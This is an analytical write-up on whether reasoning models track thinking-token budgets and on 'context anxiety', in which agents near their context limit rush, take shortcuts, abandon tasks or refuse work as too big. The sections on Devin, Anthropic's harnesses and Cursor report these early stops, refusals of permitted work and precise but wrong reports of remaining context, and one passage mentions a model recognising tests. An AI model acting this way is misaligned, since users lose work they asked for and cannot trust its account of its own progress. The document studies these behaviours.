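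## Whether reasoning models keep to a budget for their own thinking

An operator who pays by the token may want to limit how long a reasoning model thinks before it answers. If the operator allows 512 tokens and the thinking ends at about the 512th, the model may have kept count, or it may have stopped there without counting.

### Three explanations for stopping on time

The harness may have ended the thinking. It counts tokens and, at the limit, inserts the marker that closes the thinking, so the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. Or the model may have learned in training how long its thinking usually runs when the prompt contains a particular number. It may also keep a running count of the tokens it has used and adjust, for example by skipping a check when it is using them too quickly.

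These explanations predict different behavior when the budget changes. Suppose a model would think about a problem for 3,000 tokens without a limit, and the operator sets a budget of 512. In a second run, after the model has written 256 tokens, the operator raises the budget to 1,024 and tells the model. In a third, the budget is 700, a value that never occurred in training.

| | Hard cut | Learned length | Running count |
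|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 512 | Thinks at its usual pace and stops at exactly 512, often in mid-sentence | Thinks briefly from the start and ends somewhere near 512 | Ends just before 512, hurrying if it has fallen behind |
| Raised to 1,024 at token 256 | Stops at exactly 1,024 | Still ends near 512, or starts afresh and writes another 1,024, for a total of 1,280 | Writes about 768 more and ends near 1,024 |
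| Budget of 700 | Stops at exactly 700 | Ends near a familiar length such as 512, or near 700 if it learned a smooth relationship | Ends near 700 |

The count in the last column may come from outside the model. A harness could insert a signal every 64 tokens giving the fraction of the 512-token budget that remains, and the model would only have to read it. If the operator raised the budget but the harness kept sending the old signals, a model that relied on them would finish near 512 tokens, while a model that kept its own count would have a reason to continue.

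### Asking for fewer tokens

Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, studied the simplest method, writing the budget into the prompt. In their example, GPT-4o-mini adds up the hours someone spends on activities after work. The model wrote 258 tokens when told to think step by step, 86 when also given a limit of 50 tokens, and 157 when that limit was 10 instead.

The model exceeded both limits, and its answer was longer under the tighter one. Han and colleagues call this "token elasticity". They saw it again with GPT-4o-mini and Yi-lightning when they repeatedly halved the budget on college mathematics problems. They attribute it to models ignoring a limit they can't meet and going back to reasoning at length.

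This pattern fits a learned response better than a running count, because a model keeping count should have stopped as soon as it could after passing 10 tokens. A limit of 50 tokens may work as a request to be brief, while 10 is too far from anything the model has learned to do.

A stated budget can save tokens even when the model overruns it. TALE, a system by Han and colleagues, prompts the model to estimate the minimum number of tokens a question needs, then includes that estimate in the prompt. On average, this reduced token use by 67 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than 3 per cent.

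### Budget forcing

Training a model on examples that stayed within a stated token limit did not at first make it keep to one. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning examples. In one version, they added a token limit to each question by rounding the length of the example's thinking up to a power of two, so a limit of 2,048 tokens came with between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens of thinking. They then tested the model on 30 competition problems, with and without a hard cut at the limit.

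| Limit in the prompt | Average thinking tokens, no cut | Average thinking tokens, with cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 1,024 |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | 2,048 |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 4,031 |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | 5,664 |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 6,330 |

When the model's thinking was not cut off at the limit, stating the limit made almost no difference to its length. Muennighoff and colleagues give this method a control score of 40 per cent because the average length was within the limit in two of the five runs. Both had limits above 7,500 tokens, so a model that was never given the limit would have got the same score.

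Muennighoff and colleagues call this cut budget forcing, and it kept the average length of the thinking within each limit. To cut the thinking short, the harness appends the end-of-thinking marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". It can also lengthen the thinking by blocking that marker and appending "Wait". At a limit of 1,024 tokens, the cut reduced accuracy from 26.7 to 3.3 per cent, or from eight problems solved to one. At the higher limits, accuracy was the same with and without the cut.

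Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that current models cannot count tokens, so they divided the thinking into steps and trained the model to write a countdown, such as "63 steps left", before each one. With limits of 16, 32 and 64 steps, the model used an average of 123, 90 and 80 steps, and it sometimes continued the countdown into negative numbers. A failure to count does not explain these overruns, because the model had written the count itself and could read it in the context. When the thinking was forced to end at zero, the model wrote longer steps under lower limits, with 96 tokens per step at a limit of 16 steps and 56 at a limit of 256.

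Asking the model to think briefly could make it think for longer. On the competition problems, it used an average of 6,109 thinking tokens with no instruction about length, 8,033 when asked to think briefly and 9,651 when asked to think for a long time. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the request for brevity did shorten its thinking, from 3,298 tokens to 2,537.

An ordinary output cap cuts off thinking without giving the model a chance to answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on grade-school mathematics with thinking on and a total cap of 256 tokens. The average response contained 256 tokens of reasoning and no answer, and accuracy was 8.4 per cent. Budget forcing avoids this by making the model start its answer when its thinking reaches the limit.

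Some harnesses end the thinking less abruptly. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one that counts the thinking tokens and, near 95 per cent of the budget, raises the scores of the newline and the closing marker. With a budget of 512 tokens, this would begin at about token 486, and the harness would force an end at 512 if necessary. *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (Li, 2025) uses a small separate predictor to estimate at each token how much thinking remains, and steers the model's choice of words towards the budget without retraining the model. Either system could look like a model tracking its budget and finishing on time. A smooth ending is therefore evidence that the model keeps a count only if the experimenter knows that the harness didn't produce it.

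### Rewarding the right length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, got much closer to the requested lengths by making length part of the reward. They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and added an instruction to think for n tokens to each problem, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning with the reward

r = C − α|n − m|,

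where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the number of tokens the model wrote, and α is 0.0003. A correct answer that misses its target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, still well above the zero for a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

A second version, L1-Max, treats n as an upper limit. Its reward is

r = C × clip(α(n − m) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer that uses the whole allowance earns 0.5, and a shorter one earns more. L1-Max can therefore do well by stopping early whenever a problem is easy, so the fact that it stays within a limit is weaker evidence of counting than a hit on an exact target.

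Aggarwal and Welleck tested the exact version with targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. The last column of the table gives the results after 500 more training steps.

| Questions | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Root-mean-square error, more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 33.5% |

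The mean error of 3 per cent makes the model look more precise than it is, because Aggarwal and Welleck average the lengths before comparing them with the target. If the target is 512 tokens, the errors of a 412-token response and a 612-token response cancel out. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, is 18.4 per cent, or about 94 tokens at a target of 512.

Even that spread is too narrow for a model whose chance of stopping doesn't depend on how much it has written. If the model had the same small chance of stopping at every token, its lengths would vary by about 100 per cent of their average. L1's stopping must therefore depend on something that grows with the text, which could be a count of tokens or progress through a solution with a familiar number of steps.

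L1's results on other subjects suggest that it controls length through familiar patterns rather than purely by counting tokens. Counting should work equally well for general knowledge and algebra, but L1's errors were much larger on subjects outside its training, especially when the target was long and the question needed little thought. These errors don't rule out counting, because a model with an accurate count could still stop early if it had nothing more to write.

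L1 also reasons differently when the budget is small. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in responses of 4,096 tokens as in responses of 512. In one example, the model had to add 104,976 and 186,624. With a target of 512 tokens, it wrote 391,600, did not check the sum and gave a wrong answer. With a target of 3,600, it got the correct sum, 291,600, checked the square root and solved the problem. A model can fit a small budget by choosing a brisk style at the start, without monitoring how many tokens it has left.

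Every target in these tests was within the range L1 was trained on, 100 to 4,000 tokens, and stayed fixed for the whole response. L1 could have produced these results just by learning a smooth relationship between the requested number and the response length. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a later, commercial model with the same two rewards but only five budgets: 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. A request for 6,000 tokens would be a more informative test of that model than of L1, because a model that had learned five typical lengths might drift towards 4,096 or 8,192.

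### Signals inserted during thinking

*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that stating a budget once at the start is not enough. Its harness divides the budget into eighths and inserts a special control token at each division to show what fraction remains. These signals are 64 tokens apart for a budget of 512 and 1,250 apart for a budget of 10,000. Every budget uses the same eight control tokens, so the model never has to read or calculate a number of tokens.

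The model first learns what the signals mean from 41,000 worked solutions with the control tokens already inserted. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, correct formatting and the right length. The length part of the reward is

max(0, 1 − γ((B − m)/B)²),

where m is the length of the response and γ is 1 for responses within the budget and 16 for longer ones. A response 25 per cent under budget earns 0.94 on this part, and one 25 per cent over earns nothing.

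Wen and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a budget of 6,000 tokens, then on 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and finally on a mixture of all four. After each stage, they measured how often it finished within various budgets on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The harness also cut off responses at a hard limit, but these figures include only responses that ended on their own.

| Training so far | Within 2,000 | Within 4,000 | Within 10,000 |
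|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47.0% | 67.8% | 85.6% |
| 6,000, then 4,000 | 62.8% | 78.6% | 93.8% |
| 6,000, 4,000, then 3,000 | 66.4% | 84.6% | 95.4% |
| 6,000, 4,000, 3,000, then 2,000 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| All four, then a mixture | 79.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% |

At least part of the model's success comes from having learned to write responses of a certain length. The signals appeared at every stage, and "one eighth left" means the same thing whatever the budget, so if the model had simply learned to read them and adjust, practice at 6,000 tokens should have prepared it well for 2,000. But the share of responses within 2,000 tokens rose from 66.4 to 86.8 per cent when the model practised on that budget, and fell again when larger budgets came back into the training. Training on small budgets also made the model more likely to finish within 10,000 tokens, as one would expect if its answers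 had become shorter in general.

Wen and colleagues compared their method with a version that used the same reinforcement learning but no control tokens, and the version with eight signals performed better. During training, the gap between actual length and budget also shrank faster and more steadily with the signals. One signal every 250 tokens worked better than one every 50, so an inserted count can evidently be useful without being precise.

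How often a model stays within budget is an incomplete measure, because a model that always thinks briefly will keep within almost any limit. Wen and colleagues found that ThinkPrune, a competing method that trains on length limits without control tokens, stayed within budget more often than the original model but tended to stop well short of the limit. BudgetThinker used more of its budget, which is better evidence that the budget affected when it stopped.

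### A model that states its own count

Seed-OSS, an open model with 36 billion parameters that ByteDance released in August 2025, includes token counts in its thinking. The example in ByteDance's Hugging Face model card, *Seed OSS 36B Base woSyn*, has a budget of 512 tokens. Partway through the solution, the model outputs a count of 258 tokens used and 254 left. It later outputs a count of 393 used and 119 left, and finally a statement that the budget is exhausted, before starting its answer. A copy of the example on Ecosyste.ms also includes the first count, 129 used and 383 left.

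The tokens used and remaining correctly add up to 512 in each report. The reports come roughly a quarter of the budget apart, at 129, 258 and 393 tokens instead of exactly 128, 256 and 384. vLLM's *Seed OSS 36B*, a guide to running the model, shows a similar report in the solution to a problem about selling eggs, with 260 tokens used and 252 remaining.

Of all the methods, this one comes closest to having a model report its own position. The reports cover only thinking tokens, not the whole context, but the model would have to track how much it had written to make them accurate. The published examples don't show that the reports are accurate. ByteDance's example omits most of the thinking between reports, so readers can't check the figures by counting tokens.

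Seed-OSS could produce such figures from an internal representation of position. It could also start from its last report, 129, and add about 129 after detecting that another stretch of similar length has gone by. Or it could have learned that at a budget of 512 the second report usually comes after a few paragraphs and gives a number close to 258. The similarity between 258 and 260 in two unrelated problems is compatible with all three explanations.

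Changing an earlier report would help distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could stop the model after its first report, change "129" to "179" and the remainder to 333, and let it continue. A model that adds to its last report should write about 308 next, while one that relies on its actual position should stay near 258. A model reciting a memorised sequence would also write 258, so the experimenter would need a second test with more or less text between the reports.

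Models may keep less reliably to thinking budgets they weren't trained on. According to Baseten, a company that hosts Seed-OSS, ByteDance trained the model extensively on budgets that are multiples of 512 tokens. Baseten advises users to choose such values and to replace any budget below 512 with zero, which tells the model to answer directly. If the model could reliably count the tokens it had used, a budget of 700 would be no harder to keep to than one of 1,024. The advice therefore suggests that the model's behaviour depends partly on the particular budgets it was trained on, although Baseten gives no error figures for other budgets.

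### Forecasts and reports from newer models

Tests from 2026 give only indirect evidence on whether current models can state how many thinking tokens they have used or will need. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) asked coding agents to forecast the input and output tokens a programming task would take, and they tended to guess too low. The researchers then removed an example from the prompt to check whether it had caused the low guesses. Without it, most models stopped following the forecasting instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed them but underestimated even more, especially for input tokens.

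These forecasts don't isolate thinking because they cover an entire job, in which much of the input comes from files and tool output. *Lost in Context* excludes thinking from its token question by instructing the model to count only the final answer.

A model can also make its own forecast of thinking length come true. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) describes training a model to state a token budget before it answers and then to keep to it. If the model forecasts 600 tokens and stops at 600, it may have judged the problem's difficulty correctly, or it may have fitted its thinking to the length it had announced. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by replacing the stated 600 with 1,200 and seeing whether the thinking doubles.

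The best-known sign that a model has lost control of its length is that it runs into whatever cap it has. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests models on counting the items in a sequence. For shorter sequences, reasoning models' token use grew roughly in line with the number of items, but beyond a certain point it jumped straight to the cap. The researchers raised the cap to 32,768 tokens for 16 configurations that had exhausted a cap of 8,192. Eight of them kept thinking until the harness stopped them at the new cap, on sequences of only 40 to 100 items. Writing the items out once would have taken three or four tokens each, or at most 400 in all.

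Asking a model afterwards how long it thought can also be an unfair test. If the API removes thinking from earlier turns, a model asked in the next turn can no longer see the text whose length it has to estimate. An experimenter would then have to ask for the estimate during the thinking, or immediately after it in the same answer.

### Controls that vendors offer

Vendors differ in whether their thinking settings give the model a number to follow. In its June 2026 documentation, Anthropic describes a thinking budget as part of `max_tokens`, the cap on the whole response. If the cap is 8,000 tokens and the model thinks for 7,000, it has 1,000 left for its answer. The documentation explains how the API counts these tokens, but not whether Claude sees the thinking budget. Neither context awareness nor a task budget gives the model a separate count of its thinking.

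Anthropic also offers adaptive thinking, in which Claude decides how much to think about each request and has no stated budget to keep to.

OpenAI's o-series models offered low, medium and high effort settings. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) notes that users could not turn the models' thinking off. A setting like "low" doesn't specify a number of tokens, so the model can respond to it only with a learned amount of thinking. Muennighoff and colleagues guessed that OpenAI might simply change the model's instructions to match the setting. They noted that OpenAI's documentation said only that lower effort "can" reduce the number of tokens.

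Seed-OSS receives its thinking budget in the text it reads. Baseten's sample code passes `thinking_budget` to the chat template, which assembles that text, and sets `max_tokens` separately. The default budget, −1, means unlimited thinking. HyperCLOVA X THINK similarly learned from instructions that included a budget.

Reasoning settings do not always take effect. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports that several providers applied reasoning even when the request had switched it off, so the researchers checked how many reasoning tokens each model had used. A test of whether models keep to a budget needs the same check, along with a record of whether the model finished by itself or the harness stopped it.

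## Reports from deployed agents that rush as the context fills

Developers who run agents on long jobs can observe how a model behaves near its context limit without asking it to estimate how much context remains. Since September 2025, several have reported that their agents hurry, summarise or stop early as the context fills. Most of these reports concern Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Devin

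The term "context anxiety" appears to come from *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, which Cognition posted on 29 September 2025. Cognition rebuilt the harness for Devin, its coding agent, because the new model behaved in ways the company had not seen before. Cognition described Sonnet 4.5 as the first model it knew of that was aware of its own context window.

As the model neared its context limit, it summarised its progress unprompted and settled on fixes more quickly to finish the task. It also took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished, even when plenty of context remained. Its estimates of the tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low.

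Sonnet 4.5 also ran several commands or read several files at once early in a window, but became more cautious near the limit. This caution makes sense because every result adds text to the context. Cognition inferred that the model had learned in training how many tokens its tool calls would produce. The early parallel calls also filled the window faster, so the model started rushing sooner.

The model wrote notes to itself in files such as SUMMARY.md, especially near the end of its context window, and sometimes used more tokens writing them than solving the problem. When Cognition relied on these notes instead of Devin's own memory system, performance fell, partly because the model had paraphrased the task and left out important details.

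An instruction at the start of the conversation didn't stop the model from finishing early, so Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. The opening instruction may have been insufficient because Anthropic's API gives this model a new token count after each tool call, so on a long job the latest count is much closer to the model's next word than the instruction is.

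### Raising the stated limit but not the cap

Cognition also found a simpler remedy, which was to enable the beta version of Sonnet 4.5's million-token window but cap Devin's use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts. The price per token didn't rise, because Anthropic charged its higher long-context rates only for requests above 200,000 tokens.

According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2025, enabling the beta changed the total in the model's budget signal from 200,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. If Devin is 150,000 tokens into a job, the signal normally shows 50,000 tokens remaining, or a quarter of the window. With the beta enabled, it shows 850,000, or 85 per cent. At Devin's cap of 200,000 tokens, it would still show 800,000. A model that hurries when it has less than 50,000 tokens left, or less than a quarter of its window, would therefore never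 start hurrying.

This makes the remedy a rough test of four explanations for the early finishes:

| Explanation | Why the agent finishes early | Expected effect of the larger stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Budget signal | It reads that few tokens remain | The hurry disappears |
| Fixed length learned in training | Training rewarded finishing within about 200,000 tokens, whatever limit the prompt gave | The hurry continues |
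| Context rot | Its recall worsens as the context grows, and it loses track of what remains to be done | The hurry continues |
| Text that looks finished | A long record of completed steps resembles the end of a job | The hurry continues |

Cognition's result fits only the explanation that the model rushes in response to the budget signal. Training probably still contributes, because Anthropic says it trained the model to use the count of remaining tokens, and that training may have taught it to wrap up when the count is low. The result is evidence only against a habit of stopping at a fixed length regardless of the stated limit.

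Anthropic defines context rot as a decline in a model's ability to recall information from its context as the number of tokens grows. Anthropic reports the effect in all models, though some decline more gradually. Context rot may well have contributed to Devin's unfinished tasks, but it depends on the text in the context, not on the stated limit. It also doesn't explain Cognition's observation that Sonnet 4.5 wrote longer summaries when its window was shorter.

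Agents sometimes stop because a job looks finished. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* describes a harness that Anthropic presented in November 2025. One agent sets up a list of features and a progress file, and a coding agent then works through the list over many sessions. According to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode's summary of Anthropic's post, later sessions sometimes found the existing progress and wrongly declared the whole project complete. Those sessions began with little or no memory of the earlier work, so a nearly full window is an unlikely cause. Some of Devin's early finishes could have happened for the same reason, but the larger stated limit shouldn't have prevented those.

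The test assumes that only the stated limit changed. Enabling the beta may also have sent Devin's requests to servers with a different configuration, which could have affected the model in other ways. Nobody can now repeat the comparison on the same API, because by June 2026 Anthropic had limited Sonnet 4.5 to a single window of 200,000 tokens.

The remedy also does not show how the model knew its position. Cognition changed the limit L but not the position p, so an agent would have stopped hurrying whether it read p from its latest update or had an internal sense of it.

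### Whether Devin's prompts contained the count

Cognition presents the awareness as a trait of the model and doesn't mention the budget signal. But Devin's prompts very probably contained the signal, because Anthropic's API adds it automatically. The October 2025 documentation already describes both the total and the updates for Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic offered the million-token beta through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and Cognition doesn't specify which service Devin used or whether that service added the count. Devin may also not have used the API's standard format for tool calls. Some harnesses have the model write its commands as ordinary text, which the harness then finds and runs. The API might not recognise these commands as tool calls, in which case the model would have the total of 200,000 but no updates, and would have to estimate its position.

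Whether an agent receives updates on its remaining context affects how to interpret its precise but wrong figures. An agent with updates can easily produce a precise figure, but an old update would normally lead it to overstate the remaining room, not understate it as these figures do.

An old count understates the remaining space only if the context has shrunk since the count was updated. This could happen in Devin, which had its own compaction system. Anthropic's API also stripped old thinking from Sonnet 4.5's context. Suppose the model wrote in its notes that 50,000 tokens remained, and Devin then compacted the context from 150,000 tokens to 40,000. If the model repeated the old figure, it would report 50,000 tokens remaining when it had 160,000.

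Without updates, the model would have had to make up a number, perhaps a familiar one like those that recurred in the direct tests by Shao and colleagues. A precise number is therefore not evidence that a model has measured anything.

### Too little room or too little text

Cognition's finding appears to conflict with those direct tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate how much context it had used. A model that has the correct figure for its limit but underestimates how much it has used should overestimate how much remains.

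The two results concern different models. Xu and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5, the model in Devin, but their median error doesn't show whether its estimates of whole transcripts were too high or too low. Cognition's report would be consistent with estimates that were too high but would conflict with ones that were too low.

The conditions also differed. Xu and colleagues' transcripts contained no counts, so the model had to estimate the length of the text. The model in Devin probably had a count to read, so its errors could have come from outdated or misread numbers even if it had no tendency to overestimate or underestimate length.

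Developers may also notice when an agent underestimates its remaining context more often than when it overestimates it. An agent that underestimates may mention the shortage and stop, leaving an unfinished job that someone will investigate. If it overestimates, it carries on until the harness compacts its context, and the user may see nothing odd. Most of the estimates that developers noticed could therefore be too low even if the two errors were equally common. Cognition's word "consistently" may describe all the model's estimates or only the ones that attracted attention.

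### Resets and compaction in Anthropic's harnesses

Anthropic found the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 and described it in an engineering post on building complete applications without human intervention, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April. The behaviour was strong enough that compaction alone was not enough for good performance on long tasks.

The harness therefore used context resets. A reset clears the window and starts a new agent with a structured handoff document that records the previous agent's state and the next steps. Compaction keeps the same agent going and, according to Anthropic, doesn't give it a "clean slate", so context anxiety can persist. Resets solved the problem but made the harness slower and more complicated, and used extra tokens.

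If the model reacted only to the token count, resets and compaction should have worked about equally well. Suppose compaction leaves 20,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window and a reset begins with a 5,000-token handoff. The next update would show about 180,000 tokens remaining after compaction and 195,000 after the reset, which is plenty of room in both cases.

Something else must have made the difference. The summary might have preserved earlier remarks about running out of tokens, which the model then kept acting on. Timing could also have mattered, since compaction usually begins only when the context is already long. The earlier harness had its coding agent work on one feature at a time and reset the context between sessions, so many sessions may have ended before the window was nearly full.

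Sonnet 4.5 may also have made poor use of compaction. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares three models on BrowseComp, the test of persistent web searching. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 per cent whatever its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68 per cent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 per cent with the same set-up. Anthropic attributes the gains to better choices about what to remember. Sonnet 4.5 was better at recovering its place from files, so in its October 2025 prompting guide Anthropic recommended considering a fresh window instead of compaction. Resets might therefore have helped even if the model had never hurried.

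The success of resets also can't distinguish context anxiety from context rot. Anthropic treats premature wrapping up (context anxiety) and loss of coherence as the window fills (context rot) as separate problems, and credits resets with addressing both. A shorter context would improve recall regardless of the reported token count.

### Opus 4.5 and later Claude models

Anthropic reports that the behaviour faded with the next model it tried, Opus 4.5, though its accounts differ on how completely. In the post on building applications, Anthropic says that the model "largely removed that behavior on its own". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was "gone" when Opus 4.5 ran in the same harness. Anthropic dropped the resets and ran its agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. With the later Opus 4.6, the agent that built the application worked coherently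 for more than two hours.

It isn't clear whether Opus 4.5 received a token count, which affects how to interpret the improvement. The December 2025 edition of Anthropic's *What's new in Claude 4.5* lists Opus 4.5 among six models with context awareness, but the June 2026 edition of *Context windows* leaves it out. The December list also includes Sonnet 4, which fits poorly with Cognition's description of Sonnet 4.5 as the first context-aware model it had seen.

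If Opus 4.5 received no count, the budget-signal explanation predicts the improvement, and the model might still have hurried if given one. If it did receive a count, something about the model must have changed how it responded. Another difference is that the API keeps Opus 4.5's thinking from earlier turns, so its context doesn't shrink in the way that could leave Sonnet 4.5 with an outdated count.

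The behaviour persists in newer models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to a 2026 model, in rare cases during very long sessions the model may suggest starting a new session, offer to summarise and hand over the work, or cut its work short. The most common trigger, according to the guide, is a harness that shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens, which developers should avoid where possible.

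This is the most direct support for the budget-signal explanation from any model developer. Fable 5 gets no automatic count from the API, so the countdown comes from something the application's developer added. But the guide's phrase "most often" allows for cases without a countdown, and the guide doesn't give the number of either kind. The advice also seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier comparison of a model without a token count to a cook without a clock. Both can be right if a count helps a model plan but also sometimes leads it to stop too soon.

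If a harness must show the count, Anthropic suggests also telling the model that it has ample context and should not stop because of limits. This reassurance is also information about the budget, and if it is false, a model that follows it can run out of context.

The guide separately describes another kind of early stopping. Deep into a long session, Fable 5 may announce its next step without taking it, or ask permission when it already has what it needs to continue. Telling it to continue usually restarts it. Anthropic doesn't connect these pauses with token counts, so an agent that stops late in a session isn't necessarily reacting to its remaining context.

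Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, in its October 2026 edition, still warns that Claude may try to wrap up as it approaches the limit. Like the guide from a year earlier, it suggests telling the model that the harness will compact its context automatically. Without that information, wrapping up can be reasonable. A coding agent that has 10,000 tokens left and doesn't know about compaction risks losing its place halfway through an edit, so saving a partial result may be the best it can do. Missing information about the harness can therefore cause an early finish even when the token count is exactly right.

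### Other developers and missing data

Heule and Katz, engineers at Cursor, whose coding tool runs models from several companies, describe similar behaviour in *Continually improving our agent harness*. One model began refusing work as its context filled, saying the task seemed too big. Changes to the prompt reduced the behaviour. They don't name the model, so their report can't show that context anxiety extends beyond Claude.

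The symptoms also differ. Sonnet 4.5 in Devin hurried to finish, whereas Cursor's model objected to the size of the task, and Heule and Katz don't report any mention of tokens or limits. *Lost in Context*, a controlled study, applies the same term to reasoning models that give up on problems they can solve. These behaviours may have different causes. For example, a model that misjudges how much work a task needs could refuse it even with an accurate count of its remaining tokens.

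Even "context rot" has more than one meaning. Heule and Katz use it for the harm done by failed tool calls that stay in the context and lead to further mistakes, which could happen even in a short context. Context rot in Anthropic's sense could affect a long context even if everything in it is accurate.

Some of these reports also repeat the same evidence. Anthropic's three posts on Sonnet 4.5 and resets describe the same harness work, so they count as one observation. Press coverage added no new tests. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, repeated Cognition's findings alongside a separate result from Anthropic's system card, its technical report on the model. In one automated assessment, Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts. Nobody has published a comparable rate for context anxiety.

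Cognition's observations came from a short trial, as Marcu (2025) wrote on launch day in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* that the company had tested the model "over the past few days". Agents leave tasks unfinished for many reasons, so linking this behaviour to the context window would require counts of how often Devin did so on the same tasks at each context length and with each stated limit. Neither Cognition nor Anthropic has published such counts or the transcripts behind them. Cursor compares versions of its harness on real users' work, but Heule and Katz give no figures for this behaviour either.

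Transcripts would help separate the explanations. If the model wrote that it had 12,000 tokens left, a reader could check whether the context contained that number, whether the number was out of date and whether the model gave it as the reason for stopping. That reason would still need testing, because a model might stop for another reason and cite a shortage of tokens afterwards.

People can also mistake a harness fault for a trait of the model. In 2026, users complained for about two months that Claude Code had become worse. Willison (2026) writes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the harness, not to the models. One was a change meant to clear old thinking once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing thinking on every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive.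 A developer who saw only the agent's output could have blamed context rot, even though the harness was deleting text the agent needed.

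## Controlled tests of models that give up citing token limits

When a deployed agent stops early, nobody knows how many tokens the rest of the job would have needed, so it is hard to check whether it really had too few left. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose full solution has a known length. They use "context anxiety" to mean a model's doubt that it can fit a task within its token limit when it can.

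The puzzle starts with n disks stacked on one of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the solver must first move the n − 1 disks above it out of the way, and afterwards move them back on top. The minimum number of moves is therefore

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

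Seven disks take 127 moves, ten take 1,023 and twelve take 4,095.

Igbinedion and colleagues gave the puzzle to six models and asked each for some reasoning, followed by every move on its own line. They used 30 problems for each size from 2 to 12 disks, skipping 9 and 11 to save resources, for a total of 270. The problems of each size probably differ only in the peg labels and the choice of start and destination pegs, since the researchers used five sets of labels and three pegs allow six such choices. The six models made 1,620 runs, of which 1,585 were usable after API errors.

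The prompt gave no token limit, and the context was almost empty when each run began. If a model described the answer as too long, its claim was therefore about text it hadn't yet written rather than its position in the context window.

### Whether a 12-disk answer fits

A line such as "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C" takes about 13 tokens, by Igbinedion and colleagues' estimate, or about 25 with Claude's tokenizer. The 4,095 moves of the 12-disk puzzle would then compare with the models' output caps as follows:

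| Model | Output cap | Tokens for the moves | Left for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 | 64,000 | 102,375 | None (38,375 over) |
| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | 53,235 | 6,765 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | 53,235 | 12,301 |
| o4-mini | 128,000 | 53,235 | 74,765 |

Igbinedion and colleagues write that they chose the hardest puzzles so that the shortest possible answer would fit under each token cap. By their own estimate, that answer doesn't fit under the cap for either Claude model, so a Claude model was right if it said the full list was too long. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had little room to reason before answering.

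The estimate for Claude may be too high, because the paper also reports 2 per cent accuracy for Sonnet 4.5 at 12 disks, and a complete answer at that size can use at most 15.6 tokens per move under a 64,000-token cap. At 10 disks, the answer takes about 13,300 tokens, or 25,600 for Claude, which fits easily for every model.

### How often the models cited length

Igbinedion and colleagues used another language model to find runs in which a model's reasoning expressed doubt that the answer would fit. It flagged statements that the full answer would be too long, impractical or infeasible to write out, even if they didn't mention tokens or limits. A run could therefore count as anxious even if the stated concern was that a thousand lines of moves would be too long for the reader.

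| Model | Failures flagged | Accuracy, all sizes | 8 disks | 10 disks | 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% | 41% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 64% | 29% | 5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 74% | 61% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% | 55% | 16% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

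The paper calls the flagged failures "anxiety-driven" and all others "capability-driven". But the judge checked only for a statement about length, not whether the model stopped. A model that commented on the length, wrote out all the moves and got one wrong would be counted as an "anxiety-driven" failure.

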